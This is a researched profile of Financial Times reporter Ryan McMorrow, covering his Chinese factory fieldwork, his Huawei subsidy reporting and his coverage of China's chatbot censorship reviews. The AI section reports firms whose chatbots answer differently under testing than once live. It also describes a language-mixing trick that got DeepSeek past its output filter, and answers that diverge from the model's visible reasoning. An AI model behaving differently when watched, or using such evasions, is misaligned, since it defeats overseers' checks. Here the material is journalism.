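# Ryan McMorrow, Financial Times reporter on Chinese technology

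## Who is Ryan McMorrow, and what did he do before the Financial Times?

Ryan McMorrow is an American-educated journalist who reports from Beijing for the Financial Times (FT). He covers China's technology companies and the officials who regulate them. People who follow AI mostly see his byline on the FT's reports about Chinese AI developers. Before joining the FT, he worked in a foam factory and then for a news agency.

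Most of what is known about his early years comes from an undated biographical note on his author page at the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper. He graduated from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2011 with a dual degree in East Asian studies and political science. He then spent two years in northern China, living with local people and learning Mandarin, and later received a Fulbright grant, a US government award that pays for research, study or teaching abroad. By September 2013 he was working on the factory floor, which is consistent with these dates.

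McMorrow studied China's migrant workers by doing their jobs. In China the term means people who are officially registered in the countryside but work in a city, usually in a factory, in construction or in delivery. *Gongyou, the New Dangerous Class in China?*, an article in the Made in China Journal, puts their number at more than 280 million. According to the Mail & Guardian note, he harvested wheat and planted rice in Henan province, moved between construction sites, sold fruit and went down coal mines in Hunan. The note also says he wrote articles for chinadialogue, a website about China and the environment, and a blog on migrant life. Both are hard to trace now, so the foam factory is by far the best documented part of his fieldwork.

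That account is *The Barracks Are Cast of Iron*, which the American magazine Harper's published in May 2015 under the name R. W. McMorrow. Judging by the initials, the author is almost certainly Ryan McMorrow. Harper's describes the author as a freelance writer and former Fulbright scholar in China, and according to the South African note, Ryan McMorrow lived and worked in a Chinese foam factory.

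### The foam factory

On 3 September 2013, McMorrow moved into a workers' dormitory in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, in southern China, and he started work the next morning. The factory made expanded polystyrene, the light foam used in packaging and bicycle helmets. He gives the factory and its general manager the invented names JinBao and Tang. Tang told him at their first meeting how a worker must address her, and one workmate complained to him that "you foreigners" wore helmets for everything, so he was not exactly undercover. He does not say how much the managers knew about his plans to publish.

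Machines used steam to expand fine white beads of raw material into foam. Most of the machines moulded packaging and dropped the pieces down cloth chutes to the floor below, where each worker gathered at least five thousand a day. About a fifth made helmets, and McMorrow's job was to prise the helmets out of their moulds. The plant's roughly 270 workers, in day and night shifts, produced about 130,000 pieces of foam and 9,000 helmet baskets a day. The production floor had no air conditioning and could get hotter than 100°F (about 38°C).

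JinBao lost about 8 per cent of its 270 workers each month, or about 22 people, so nearly as many left in a year as there were jobs. The recruiter at the gate, Xiao Li, told McMorrow that the factory took the workers no one else wanted. He was looking for dark-skinned peasants who could *chi ku*, or endure hardship, though the factory denied any such preference. Many of the foam collectors were older men, and one of them explained that the electronics factories didn't want workers with slow hands. Other employers in Dongguan were also short of workers. Recruitment banners covered factory walls across the city, which had 4.34 million registered migrants and an unknown number of unregistered ones.

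McMorrow tells most of this through his roommate, Mo Rupeng, a 27-year-old from a village of 1,400 people in Guangxi, where his wife and two children still lived. Mo had run away to Dongguan at seventeen with his $300 in savings. Now he walked in circles for eleven hours a shift, wearing a straw hat, rain boots and earplugs, under machines that dripped boiling water on his head. The foreman rated him among the fastest collectors in the building. Their dormitory room slept eight, but the other men had moved out because of the bedbugs, and Mo's back was covered in bites.

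By mid-September Mo had resigned and was waiting to collect his wages. He and other workers said that JinBao held back the first month's pay to stop people from quitting. A factory spokesperson told Harper's that it never withheld anyone's salary. On 23 September, the night before his final shift, Mo disappeared with his bamboo mat and phone charger. His replacement walked off the floor within five minutes, so the foreman told McMorrow to take the job.

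About three weeks later, Mo was back at the gate in his pink uniform. He had rested at home, returned to Dongguan, looked at other factories and found that they were all alike.

Dongguan's minimum wage was about $1.32 an hour, and the law required overtime pay of at least one and a half times a worker's normal wage. Many workers told McMorrow that they got no hourly overtime pay, only a small sum for each piece of foam, and some said this added up to less than the hourly rate. They said that when they complained to the factory's trade union, they learned that its chairwoman was General Manager Tang. The spokesperson denied both claims. Harper's added this passage after the article first appeared and marked it as an addition.

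Mo's own figures don't settle the dispute. He expected to earn between $16 and $22 a day for 41 days, money that had to help support six people. Eight hours at the minimum wage plus three at the overtime rate come to about $16.50, so his estimate ranges from roughly the legal minimum to somewhat above it. This calculation is rough because it leaves out any extra pay due for rest days and assumes that all eleven hours counted as working time. Mo's total pay could have been close to the legal minimum even if the factory miscalculated his overtime.

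About a month after McMorrow left, a twenty-year-old worker climbed into one of the helmet machines to retrieve a helmet, and the two-ton steel mould closed on him and killed him. McMorrow did not see it. The description of the scene comes from Mo, who was collecting foam on the floor below when blood came down the chute. The factory's cameras showed that the young man had pressed the wrong button before he climbed in. Police and several government agencies investigated for a week, and according to the spokesperson, JinBao reached a settlement with the family. Mo said that when he tried to quit, the factory threatened to keep his pay because it was short of workers. A week later Li found a replacement, and Mo left with his money. He then drove a delivery truck, working longer hours than at JinBao for better pay.

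The title comes from a proverb that Li quoted when McMorrow asked how a factory could run with so many people leaving: the barracks are iron, and the soldiers flow through like water.

McMorrow saw the bedbugs, the working conditions and the night-shift canteen's leftovers himself, but he relied on workers' accounts for the withheld wages, the overtime and the threat after the accident. The company disputed the claims about wages and overtime. It also said that the plant ran six days a week, not seven as McMorrow reported, and that for environmental reasons it circulated fresh air on the factory floor instead of using air conditioning. Because the factory's name was changed, no outsider can check any of this against court or labour records. The account also covers only one factory, over a matter of weeks. Still, the magazine put the accusations to the company and printed its answers, several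 in footnotes beside the passages they contradict.

### From freelance work to Agence France-Presse

A one-line professional profile from his time at the FT lists two earlier employers, The New York Times and Agence France-Presse (AFP), the Paris-based news agency. It gives no dates, job title or articles for the Times, so it is unclear what he wrote there or whether he was on the staff.

AFP sells its stories to newspapers and websites around the world, and many of them keep the writer's name. On 19 June 2018, for example, the Mail & Guardian ran a story under McMorrow's byline about China accusing President Donald Trump of "blackmail" over a new threat of tariffs. His author page there lists more stories about the trade dispute from the following months, along with a report that the number of Chinese dollar billionaires had fallen to 620.

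He also returned to factory labour, this time from a desk. In *Apple Watch supplier under fire over China student labour* (2018), dated 30 October, McMorrow reported that Apple was investigating a plant in southwest China after SACOM, a Hong Kong labour rights group, accused it of forcing students to assemble watches. SACOM said many of the students had to do the work, including night shifts, to get their vocational degrees. One intern told SACOM that almost all the workers on the lines reassembling watches that had failed quality checks were students, and a student said the factory could not run without them. The American reprint, *Apple Watch Supplier Under Fire Over China Student Labor* (2018), includes Apple's reply that the plant, Quanta Chongqing, was a new supplier and that three audits between March and June had found no student interns.

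Both accounts could be true, since interns could have arrived after June. But in this story McMorrow was relaying interviews that SACOM, an advocacy group, had conducted, whereas in Dongguan he had shared a room with his main witness.

### State aid for Huawei

McMorrow's most substantial piece for the agency was *Huawei a key beneficiary of China subsidies that US wants ended*, published on 30 May 2019. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that he would keep covering at the FT, was then at the centre of the trade war. Trump had moved to block its dealings with American companies, and Chinese industrial subsidies were a sticking point in the talks between the two governments. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told the BBC in February that the company received no subsidies. McMorrow tested that denial, largely against documents that Huawei itself had published.

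The evidence is firmest on the grants. Huawei's annual reports showed that it had received 11 billion yuan, about $1.6 billion, over ten years. More than half of this came from China as "unconditional government grants", which Huawei described in its 2009 report as a reward for its contribution to developing new technology. From the same reports, McMorrow found that grants peaked at 0.8 per cent of sales in 2011 and then mattered less as revenue soared. Citing public records but no particular document, he also reported that more than a hundred of Huawei's top engineers had received bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from the city of Shenzhen in the previous year. Huawei said that staff at other companies could get such incentives too.

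Huawei had built a new campus in Dongguan, including a replica of the Palace of Versailles, on 127 hectares that the city zoned for research and sold to it at about a tenth of the price of nearby residential land. That comparison somewhat overstates the discount, because land restricted to research would normally be cheaper than land for housing. A second set of sales is stronger evidence. Between 2015 and 2018 a Huawei subsidiary bought 46 hectares by a lake for more than 20,000 employee apartments. It paid about a sixth of the going rate, in auctions that the city had arranged so that there was only one bidder. McMorrow put the saving at up to 16.5 billion yuan, 1.5 times the value of ten years of grants. Some of that benefit passed to employees, who could buy an apartment for about a third of what the neighbours paid if they stayed three years and met other conditions. For both the land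 and the bonuses, he cites public records without naming the individual files, so readers would have to find them to redo the calculation.

McMorrow also examined loans that went to Huawei's customers rather than to Huawei itself. China Development Bank, a state bank that lends in support of government policy, agreed a $10 billion credit line with Huawei in 2004 and tripled it in 2009. Foreign telecoms companies could borrow cheaply from the bank to buy Huawei's equipment. McMorrow traced the loans to one borrower, the Brazilian company Telemar Norte Leste, which took $500 million in 2009 at well below the market rate, with no repayment of principal for two years. In late 2015 its struggling parent, Oi, secured $1.2 billion in China on even cheaper terms, half to buy Huawei equipment and half to refinance debt. Six months later Oi filed for the largest bankruptcy in Brazil's history, owing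 the bank $650 million. Under the new terms, the bank would receive no payments until 2023.

The bank's president, Zheng Zhijie, was an unusually good source for McMorrow on the purpose of this lending. Zheng told AFP that demand for infrastructure had fallen at home, so the excess capacity had to go abroad, and that the loans to buy Chinese goods needed "a Chinese element". He treated failures like Oi's as ordinary business risk. The article also cites US Export-Import Bank data showing that China had spent more on export support each year since 2015 than all 36 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, combined. The American bank exists to finance US exports, so it has an interest in the matter.

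Claire Reade, a former assistant US trade representative, thought the land, grants and export finance together looked like significant subsidies, which other countries could challenge at the World Trade Organization if their own companies were harmed. Kristen Hopewell of the University of Edinburgh said the credit line could breach the international rules on export credit, which China had declined to sign. Neither of them said outright that rules had been broken, and the article doesn't claim it either.

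A Huawei spokeswoman said Ren had meant only that the company got no *special* government aid. She said Huawei, like other companies, received research subsidies from governments in several places, and that it was "unfair" to call them a key factor in its success. On the land, she said Huawei paid taxes and contributed to Dongguan's development. The 0.8 per cent figure supports her on the grants, since a company does not grow to Huawei's size on money that never reached 1 per cent of its sales. But the figure doesn't cover the land or the export loans, and her reply on those was much weaker. The three kinds of help also can't be added together. A grant is cash and a land discount is a saving, but how much a customer's loan helped Huawei depends on whether the customer would otherwise have bought from someone else.

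The Inquirer in the Philippines published a shorter version of the story on the same day, without a byline. It leaves out the word "unfair" and two figures, the 0.8 per cent peak and the 16.5 billion yuan, one of which was the best number for Huawei and the other the best number against it.

The Wall Street Journal also used company statements and land-registry documents to investigate Huawei's state support, according to the communications society of the engineers' association IEEE. The Journal had subsidy specialists, including Usha Haley of Wichita State University, check its method. McMorrow reports no such check on his land calculation, and the two outside experts he quotes discuss trade law.

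## What does he cover at the Financial Times, and with whom?

McMorrow moved from AFP to the FT between 30 May 2019, when AFP published his Huawei investigation, and 2 December 2020, the date of his earliest traceable FT byline. A professional profile from his time at the FT lists him as its China corporate technology reporter.

He was reporting from Beijing in January 2021 and January 2023, according to FT datelines, and was still writing for the paper in October 2025. His title and city as of late 2026 are unconfirmed.

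### Food delivery and the couriers

In December 2020 McMorrow wrote about the results of Meituan, a Chinese technology group with a large food delivery business, and about the new freight networks of Chinese online sellers. In January 2021 he wrote about food delivery workers.

In *Chinese courier sets fire to himself in protest over unpaid Alibaba wages*, Yang and McMorrow (2021) reported on Liu Jin, a 45-year-old driver in the eastern city of Taizhou. Liu had worked for Ele.me, Alibaba's food delivery platform, and had recently signed up with Meituan, according to two people with direct knowledge of the case. One of them said he had a pay dispute with Ele.me's local partner, which managed its drivers, when he tried to resign. According to a crowdfunding page his daughter set up, he faced more than Rmb1m (about $155,000) in medical bills for burns to 80 per cent of his body. Mo Rupeng had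 made a similar complaint in Dongguan about a factory that withheld his pay when he wanted to leave.

The headline attributes the unpaid wages to Alibaba, but by this person's account the dispute was with the local partner. The distinction is central to the story because Chinese technology companies had outsourced the hiring and management of millions of couriers to small firms. Some of these firms skirted labour laws, which were strict on paper but weakly enforced. In December 2020 another Ele.me driver, a 43-year-old surnamed Han, had collapsed and died while delivering food. Ele.me said it had no direct employment relationship with Han, and his family initially received Rmb2,000. After a public backlash, the company apologised and raised its offer to Rmb600,000.

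Meituan took in Rmb20.7bn ($3.2bn) from food delivery between July and September 2020, a third more than in the same months of 2019. Pay per order had fallen in recent years, according to China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group in Hong Kong. Aidan Chau of the group thought a constant supply of new drivers let the platforms demand more work for less money. Jenny Chan, a sociologist at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, said a platform first offers each order at a rock-bottom price and then gradually raises it, so a driver who waits for a better price risks losing the job to someone who doesn't.

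The claim about pay is the weakest of these because the article gives no figures for it. Rising revenue doesn't help establish it either, since a platform can earn more by handling more orders. The article also doesn't give the sum Liu was claiming. Ele.me said it was still investigating, Meituan declined to comment, and the Taizhou government did not reply.

### The crackdown and "golden shares"

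In November 2020 Beijing cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company carved out of Jack Ma's Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. McMorrow's FT colleague Eleanor Olcott (2024) wrote that the authorities called Ma in for "supervisory interviews", and that a wider campaign followed against technology companies they saw as monopolistic or at odds with Communist Party values. The campaign brought heavy fines and lasted about two years.

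Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Under the new arrangement, ten people, including Ma, other managers and staff, would each vote independently (Chen, 2023, *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group*). Ant publishes no accounts of its own, but in a story that the NZ Herald republished, the FT calculated from Alibaba's earnings reports that Ant's annual profit had fallen by more than half in 2022, to Rmb30.9bn. It is unclear how much McMorrow contributed to the FT's coverage of Ma and Ant.

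In June 2022 he reported on job cuts that followed the crackdown. It's hard to say how many job losses the crackdown itself caused. Two years later, Olcott also blamed the collapse of Chinese start-up investment on the Covid-19 lockdowns, the bursting of the property bubble, a stagnant stock market and the departure of American investors. Most of these would have hurt established technology companies too.

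McMorrow wrote his best documented FT story from these years with Qianer Liu and Cheng Leng in January 2023. They reported that the Chinese government was retreating from fines on big technology companies while buying small stakes in their local operations. It was retreating because the economy was stuttering and the fines had scared off foreign investors. The NZ Herald republished the story with their byline, and the Irish Times version, dated 13 January, is titled *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

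These are "golden shares", which carry special rights over certain business decisions. In China they are called "special management shares", and since 2015 the state has commonly used them to influence private news and content companies. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1 per cent of the company, a board seat and the right to review content. A 1 per cent holding would normally give a shareholder almost no influence, so the power comes from the board seat and the right to review content.

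The FT had seen documents showing how this worked at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021 three state groups paid Rmb2mn for 1 per cent of its main Chinese unit, Beijing ByteDance Technology. One was a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. At that price the whole unit would have been worth Rmb200mn, or about €27mn, which is hard to believe as a market price because the unit held the licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

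The stake came with the right to nominate one of the unit's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. A decade earlier Wu had written on Weibo, China's version of Twitter, that his one wish was to cut off the "dog head" of liberal Chinese people with western values.

The company charter gave Wu a say over strategy, mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors could outvote him on some of this. He had more power over content, because he could chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and he had a say in choosing the editor in chief, the title Chinese internet companies give their chief censor. McMorrow and his colleagues wrote that Wu had the right to appoint this person, but the clause they quote only requires his approval to appoint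 or dismiss the editor, which amounts to a veto.

Business records showed that an entity under the CAC's investment fund had taken 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou on 4 January 2023. Two people involved in the deal told the reporters that the regulator wanted tighter control over content at Alibaba's video service Youku and its web browser UCWeb. The subsidiary also appointed a director named Zhou Mo. The reporters noted that the CAC had a mid-level official of the same name, but did not say whether the two were the same person.

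Bloomberg then found the stake and the new director in a corporate database, according to Daily Maverick's *Alibaba, Tencent fall on report Beijing taking golden shares* (2023). This confirms the purchase, but the two unnamed people are still the only source for the regulator's purpose. The Alibaba business involved was small, with about 4 per cent of the group's revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*.

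Three people whom Tencent, China's other internet giant, had briefed expected the state to take a stake in one of its main Chinese subsidiaries, but the terms were still under discussion. Another person said that Tencent was pushing for a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, to hold the shares instead of the Beijing fund. Executives at the video site Bilibili wanted a Shanghai body for the same role. The sources gave no reason for these preferences. Perhaps the companies expected a city that depends on them for jobs and taxes to be more lenient.

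ByteDance replied that the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". The documents are strong evidence of state power over what people see on Douyin, but they concern only the Chinese unit, so they neither contradict ByteDance's reply nor show whether the state has power over TikTok. Two people did say that executives had removed "ByteDance" from the unit's name in 2022 to distance Wu from the global products.

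### Chips and export controls

US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Their main effect on Chinese AI companies was to cut off access to Nvidia's best chips, though the rules had gaps. In November 2024 Olcott reported that American offices of Chinese technology groups could still use those chips through data centres in the United States.

Huawei was affected by such restrictions early. In September 2024 McMorrow reported on a teardown of a Huawei laptop that still relied on foreign parts. In a teardown, engineers take a device apart and identify who made each component.

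Other teardowns had led to similar conclusions. In August 2023 Huawei had surprised Washington with a phone whose 7-nanometre processor came from SMIC, a chipmaker in Shanghai. (A smaller number generally means a more advanced chip.) When Huawei then released the Qingyun L540, a laptop with a 5-nanometre chip, some people thought SMIC had made another major advance. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took one apart for Bloomberg and found that the chip came from Taiwan and dated from 2020, around the time US sanctions cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese supplier (The Japan Times, 2024). The firm's *Huawei Qingyun L540-011 Deep Dive Teardown* also reports memory chips from Western Digital, an American company, and SK Hynix, a South Korean one, in two versions of the laptop, along with many Chinese chips.

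Foreign parts like these are good evidence that Huawei could not yet make everything in China, but much weaker evidence that anyone broke the rules. A processor from 2020 may have come from a stockpile, and a teardown can't show who sold a part to Huawei or when.

The dispute over technology had reached Europe by October 2025, when McMorrow covered the Dutch seizure of the chipmaker Nexperia. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, but its owner was Wingtech, a Chinese company on a US blacklist. In September 2025 the US Department of Commerce extended its restrictions to subsidiaries, including Nexperia, according to The Decoder. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a Cold War-era law to take temporary control of the company. A Dutch court soon removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and on 4 October China halted exports of Nexperia chips, according to the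 Brussels think tank Bruegel.

Karremans said he acted because Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cited unnamed people close to the situation as saying that Zhang had also planned to ship machines out of Germany and the UK. Wingtech accused the Dutch government of "geopolitical bias", according to Semafor's *Dutch government takes control of China-owned chipmaker in rare intervention*.

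The US had certainly applied pressure. Law in Action's blog post *Nationalizing a Crown Jewel*, which dates the seizure a few days earlier, to 25 September, reports that US officials at a June 2025 meeting called it "problematic" that the Chinese owner was still chief executive. But the Dutch explanation could still be true, because Washington could have wanted Zhang out while he really was packing up machines.

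Semafor also quoted the FT's description of the takeover as an "escalation of an existing trend" of governments pressing companies to undo holdings they consider geopolitical risks. It credited only the newspaper, so the phrase may not be McMorrow's. After the seizure, Honda had to cut production at a Canadian plant, Presidents Trump and Xi met, and the chips began to leave China again in November. The Dutch government then gave control back, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

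### His co-authors and Eleanor Olcott

McMorrow shared the byline on the two FT stories best documented here. He wrote the courier story of 12 January 2021 with Yuan Yang, and the golden shares story of January 2023 with Liu and Leng, who were in Hong Kong. Nian Liu in Beijing is credited with additional reporting on both.

Yang covered technology for the FT for five years and became its deputy Beijing bureau chief, according to Quartz's *Yuan Yang, the witness to declining press freedom in China*. As a board member of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, Yang saw harassment and expulsions of foreign journalists increase after the pandemic began. This is probably one reason the golden shares story names none of its human sources, although people who leak company business tend to want anonymity in any country.

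Eleanor Olcott is the FT's China technology correspondent. According to the World Economic Forum's page *Eleanor Olcott*, she studied at Cambridge and at Schwarzman College, part of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and worked as a China policy analyst at the research firm TS Lombard. She lived in Hong Kong and Taiwan before moving to Beijing, according to *Eleanor Olcott*, a speaker page from the business school CKGSB.

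Her beat overlaps heavily with McMorrow's, which makes some joint stories likely, but there is too little evidence to call them frequent partners. Her name is not on the courier story or the golden shares story, and his is not on three of her articles from late 2024 that were included in an entry for the Society of Publishers in Asia's awards.

For the longest of the three articles, on venture capital, Olcott and Wang Xueqiao spoke to 11 executives at investment firms, most of whom wanted to stay anonymous. Two said that founders now had to take personal liability for buying back investors' shares, and one of the two required founders to stake their house and car. The article reports that the number of new Chinese start-ups fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. According to a note on its chart, the count consists mainly of companies that had received venture capital, so some of the fall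 reflects a shortage of money rather than of founders. The other two articles, both on AI, cover how Chinese developers cut their costs and how Chinese companies were recruiting in Silicon Valley.

One of the low-cost developers in Olcott's October 2024 article was DeepSeek, which became famous three months later. Olcott wrote the FT's widely read account of its rise with Zijing Wu, another FT reporter, and without McMorrow. *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) was published on 24 January 2025. Olcott had first written about the company in the summer of 2024, according to the notes to the FT podcast episode *The story behind DeepSeek's breakthrough*.

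## What has he reported about AI, and does he state views of his own?

McMorrow's best documented story about AI is on censorship. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024) describes how officials test Chinese large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. McMorrow and his co-author, Tina Hu, filed it from Beijing, and the FT published it on 17 July 2024.

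The officials work for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator whose investment fund appeared in the golden shares story. The CAC also reviews AI models offered to the public. Since 2023 its rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of political and moral values. The rules also ban content that subverts state authority, and developers must pass a security evaluation and register their algorithms before release, according to Yu in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. By early 2024 the CAC had approved 40 models and applications. The licensing system was therefore already publicly known, and McMorrow and Hu added an account of the review from people who had been through it.

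### Inside the review

Several people involved told the FT that the CAC had forced technology companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI, to take part. Officials from the regulator's local branches asked each model a long list of questions in batches, many about President Xi Jinping or other politically sensitive subjects. They also reviewed each model's training data and "other safety processes". The article doesn't describe those processes or specify how many questions the officials asked, how they marked the answers or what score counted as a pass.

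An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team came to the office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed for reasons that weren't very clear, so staff asked peers at other companies, guessed at the problem, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The account comes from a single unnamed person at an unnamed company, and neither the CAC nor the five companies the FT approached immediately responded to requests for comment.

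The written rules are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. In guidance published in February 2024, China told AI companies to collect thousands of sensitive keywords and questions that violate core socialist values. McMorrow and Hu give the examples "inciting the subversion of state power" and "undermining national unity". Companies are supposed to update the keywords every week.

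Engineers told the reporters that the work was difficult, partly because they had to train their models on a lot of English text. They first remove problematic material from the training data and then build the keyword database. The first step evidently misses some material, since an employee at a leading Beijing start-up called its underlying model "very, very uninhibited", which made the later filtering extremely important.

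Officials didn't want companies to avoid trouble by having their chatbots refuse every political question. Under the February standards, a model should not reject more than 5 per cent of questions. Staff at firms that help technology companies through the review also described a limit on refusals.

Taken literally, the 5 per cent limit is hard to reconcile with the banned keywords, since so many of the test questions are political. It makes more sense if the limit applies only to questions that officials want answered, but the article doesn't specify this.

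The limit also seems to matter much less after the test. A developer at a Shanghai internet company said that models have to respond during testing, "but once they go live, no one is watching". Some companies had therefore blocked all topics related to Xi. Industry insiders cited Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, which rejected most questions about him. The developer presumably meant that no one was counting refusals, because the companies would have had no reason to block the topic if no one were watching the answers.

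### The answer that disappeared

McMorrow and Hu could check the results themselves by using the chatbots. Most of the chatbots rejected questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989, or about whether Xi looks like Winnie the Pooh. Baidu's Ernie suggested trying a different question, and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen replied that it had not yet learned how to answer.

Questions that are less obviously forbidden are harder for developers, because the chatbot has to answer them acceptably. The FT asked a chatbot from 01.AI whether China has human rights and whether Xi is a great leader. The company's Yi-large model gave a nuanced answer that included critics' view that Xi's policies had further limited free speech and human rights. Soon afterwards, an apology for being unable to provide the information replaced the answer.

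Huan Li, who was building a chatbot called Chatie.IO, explained how this works. Developers find it very hard to control what a language model writes, so they add a second system to check the output. This is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into predefined groups, as a spam filter does with email. If the classifier puts an answer in a sensitive group, the system replaces it. Users can see the original first because the system checks the answer while it is already on display.

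In this case, the censorship was more in the product around the model than in the model itself. Yu's tests from early 2024 support that reading. Yu put political questions to a version of Yi on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and found no apparent censorship. But DeepSeek's model gave answers that favoured the Communist Party both on Hugging Face and on the company's own website, which suggests that its training played a larger part in the censorship.

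This kind of filter is also fairly easy to fool. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, Peter Gostev, head of AI at the online card company Moonpig, got DeepSeek's public chatbot to discuss Tiananmen by mixing languages and swapping words. Without these changes, the chatbot deleted its messages on taboo subjects.

### What the Fudan test measured

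ByteDance had less need for a replacement system, at least for the question about Xi. Its chatbot, Doubao, gave the FT a long list of Xi's accomplishments and called him "undoubtedly a great leader". Chinese experts told the reporters that ByteDance had gone furthest in building a model that skilfully repeats the government's positions. In its summary, The Decoder mistakenly credits ByteDance with a lead in replacing answers in real time.

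The only figures supporting the experts' view come from a research lab at Fudan University in Shanghai, which asked chatbots difficult questions about core socialist values. ByteDance's chatbot had the highest "safety compliance rate", at 66.4 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1 per cent.

The score measures how well the answers complied with official values, not whether they were true, and a more accurate answer to a question like the one about human rights might well score worse. Even the highest-scoring model fell short about a third of the time. GPT-4o's result is not much of a failure, since OpenAI did not build the model to satisfy Chinese censors. McMorrow and Hu don't say how many questions the lab asked or who judged the answers. They also don't say whether it tested the models alone or the finished chatbots with their filters on, which could make a large difference for a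 product like 01.AI's.

According to the story, Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's "great firewall" against foreign websites, told a technical conference in Beijing that public models needed real-time monitoring as well as safety filings. He was developing safety protocols that he hoped all Chinese AI companies would adopt. Beijing had also introduced a chatbot based on Xi's political philosophy and on official literature that the CAC supplied, according to a passage from the story quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

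### What later tests confirm and correct

McMorrow and Hu reported only that the controls were a burden. Language Log, a blog hosted by the University of Pennsylvania, reproduced much of their story and predicted in a running commentary that the tests would doom Chinese AI to "abject failure". That prediction was wrong. DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Chinese labs later accounted for six of the 20 most capable models ranked by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

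Disappearing answers turned out to be common. In 2025 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, the newer name for Tongyi Qianwen. The group's *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes what happened when testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, but when it reached "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, the entire text vanished. The same happened when they asked it to compare the leadership styles of Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

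The blocks on Xi also persisted. ChinaFile reports that even "who is Xi Jinping?" was beyond DeepSeek's "current scope".

Later work shows that censorship more often takes forms other than refusal. Three researchers at the University of Southern California gave DeepSeek R1 more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive. The model gave no answer to fewer than 2 per cent of them. More often, it answered with propaganda or answered a different question. The researchers also compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answers, and ChinaFile says that more than 11 per cent of the answers did not match either the reasoning or the question.

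The study can't establish whether the 5 per cent limit explains that low refusal rate. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can run a copy without the company's filter. ChinaFile doesn't say whether the researchers used such a copy or DeepSeek's own app, where refusals are more common.

Ernie and Qwen seem to have changed in a similar way. Both refused to answer the FT's most sensitive questions in 2024, and a year later Reporters Without Borders found that they gave longer and sometimes completely misleading answers. Qwen, for example, called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, "baseless speculation". The FT and Reporters Without Borders asked different questions, so this is only a rough comparison.

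Asking in another language no longer helped much either. Yu had found in early 2024 that Qianwen and another Chinese model, Baichuan, were more likely to give liberal answers in English, but Reporters Without Borders later got almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

DeepSeek's controls were apparently getting tighter. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, found that R1 at first gave a detailed answer, with a subtle official slant, to a question about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. After an update in May 2025, its answer was less detailed and more firmly in favor of China's position, Global Voices reported that July.

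Published weights are the biggest complication for the system McMorrow and Hu described. The CAC can audit a Chinese chatbot before launch, but once a model's weights are online, foreigners can run or retrain it as they like. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 within weeks of its release and said it had removed the censorship and pro-Beijing bias. Some of the slant comes from training and is harder to remove. ChinaFile found no clear sign of whether the Chinese government minds.

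All of these tests examine chatbots from the outside. They can't confirm what happened in the conference room in Hangzhou, and they don't show whether the 5 per cent limit was still in force in 2026.

### "Safety" mostly means political content

The story refers to safety tests, safety filings and a safety compliance rate. People who worry about advanced AI often use "safety" to mean something else, such as preventing a system from escaping human control. The difference is partly due to translation. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Chinese policy documents switch between the two English words without much consistency, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*.

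All the questions that McMorrow and Hu quote are political. They mention no test of whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon, though the undescribed "safety processes" might have included one. A high score at Fudan is therefore almost no evidence of whether people could keep control of a more powerful model.

Chinese officials also count some other things as safety. In early 2024, a research academy under the industry ministry, which is separate from the CAC, developed a benchmark of 400,000 prompts. According to Global Voices, it covers privacy, business secrets and users' psychological well-being as well as political correctness. In December 2025, China proposed rules to protect children from chatbot content that encourages gambling, violence or other harmful behaviour, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that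 studies China. Both efforts go well beyond politics, but they still mostly concern what a chatbot says to its users.

Chinese officials also talk about loss of control. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and said AI must always remain under human control. Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy, says the line about human control is standard wording, and that "loss of control" can refer to state, human or industrial control, depending on the context. In the 2010s officials used "controllable" to refer vaguely to state control over the technology, and they began to mention human control explicitly only in the early 2020s. China's first technical document on emergency responses for generative AI still dealt mainly with risky content.

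### The Shanghai proposal and other AI stories

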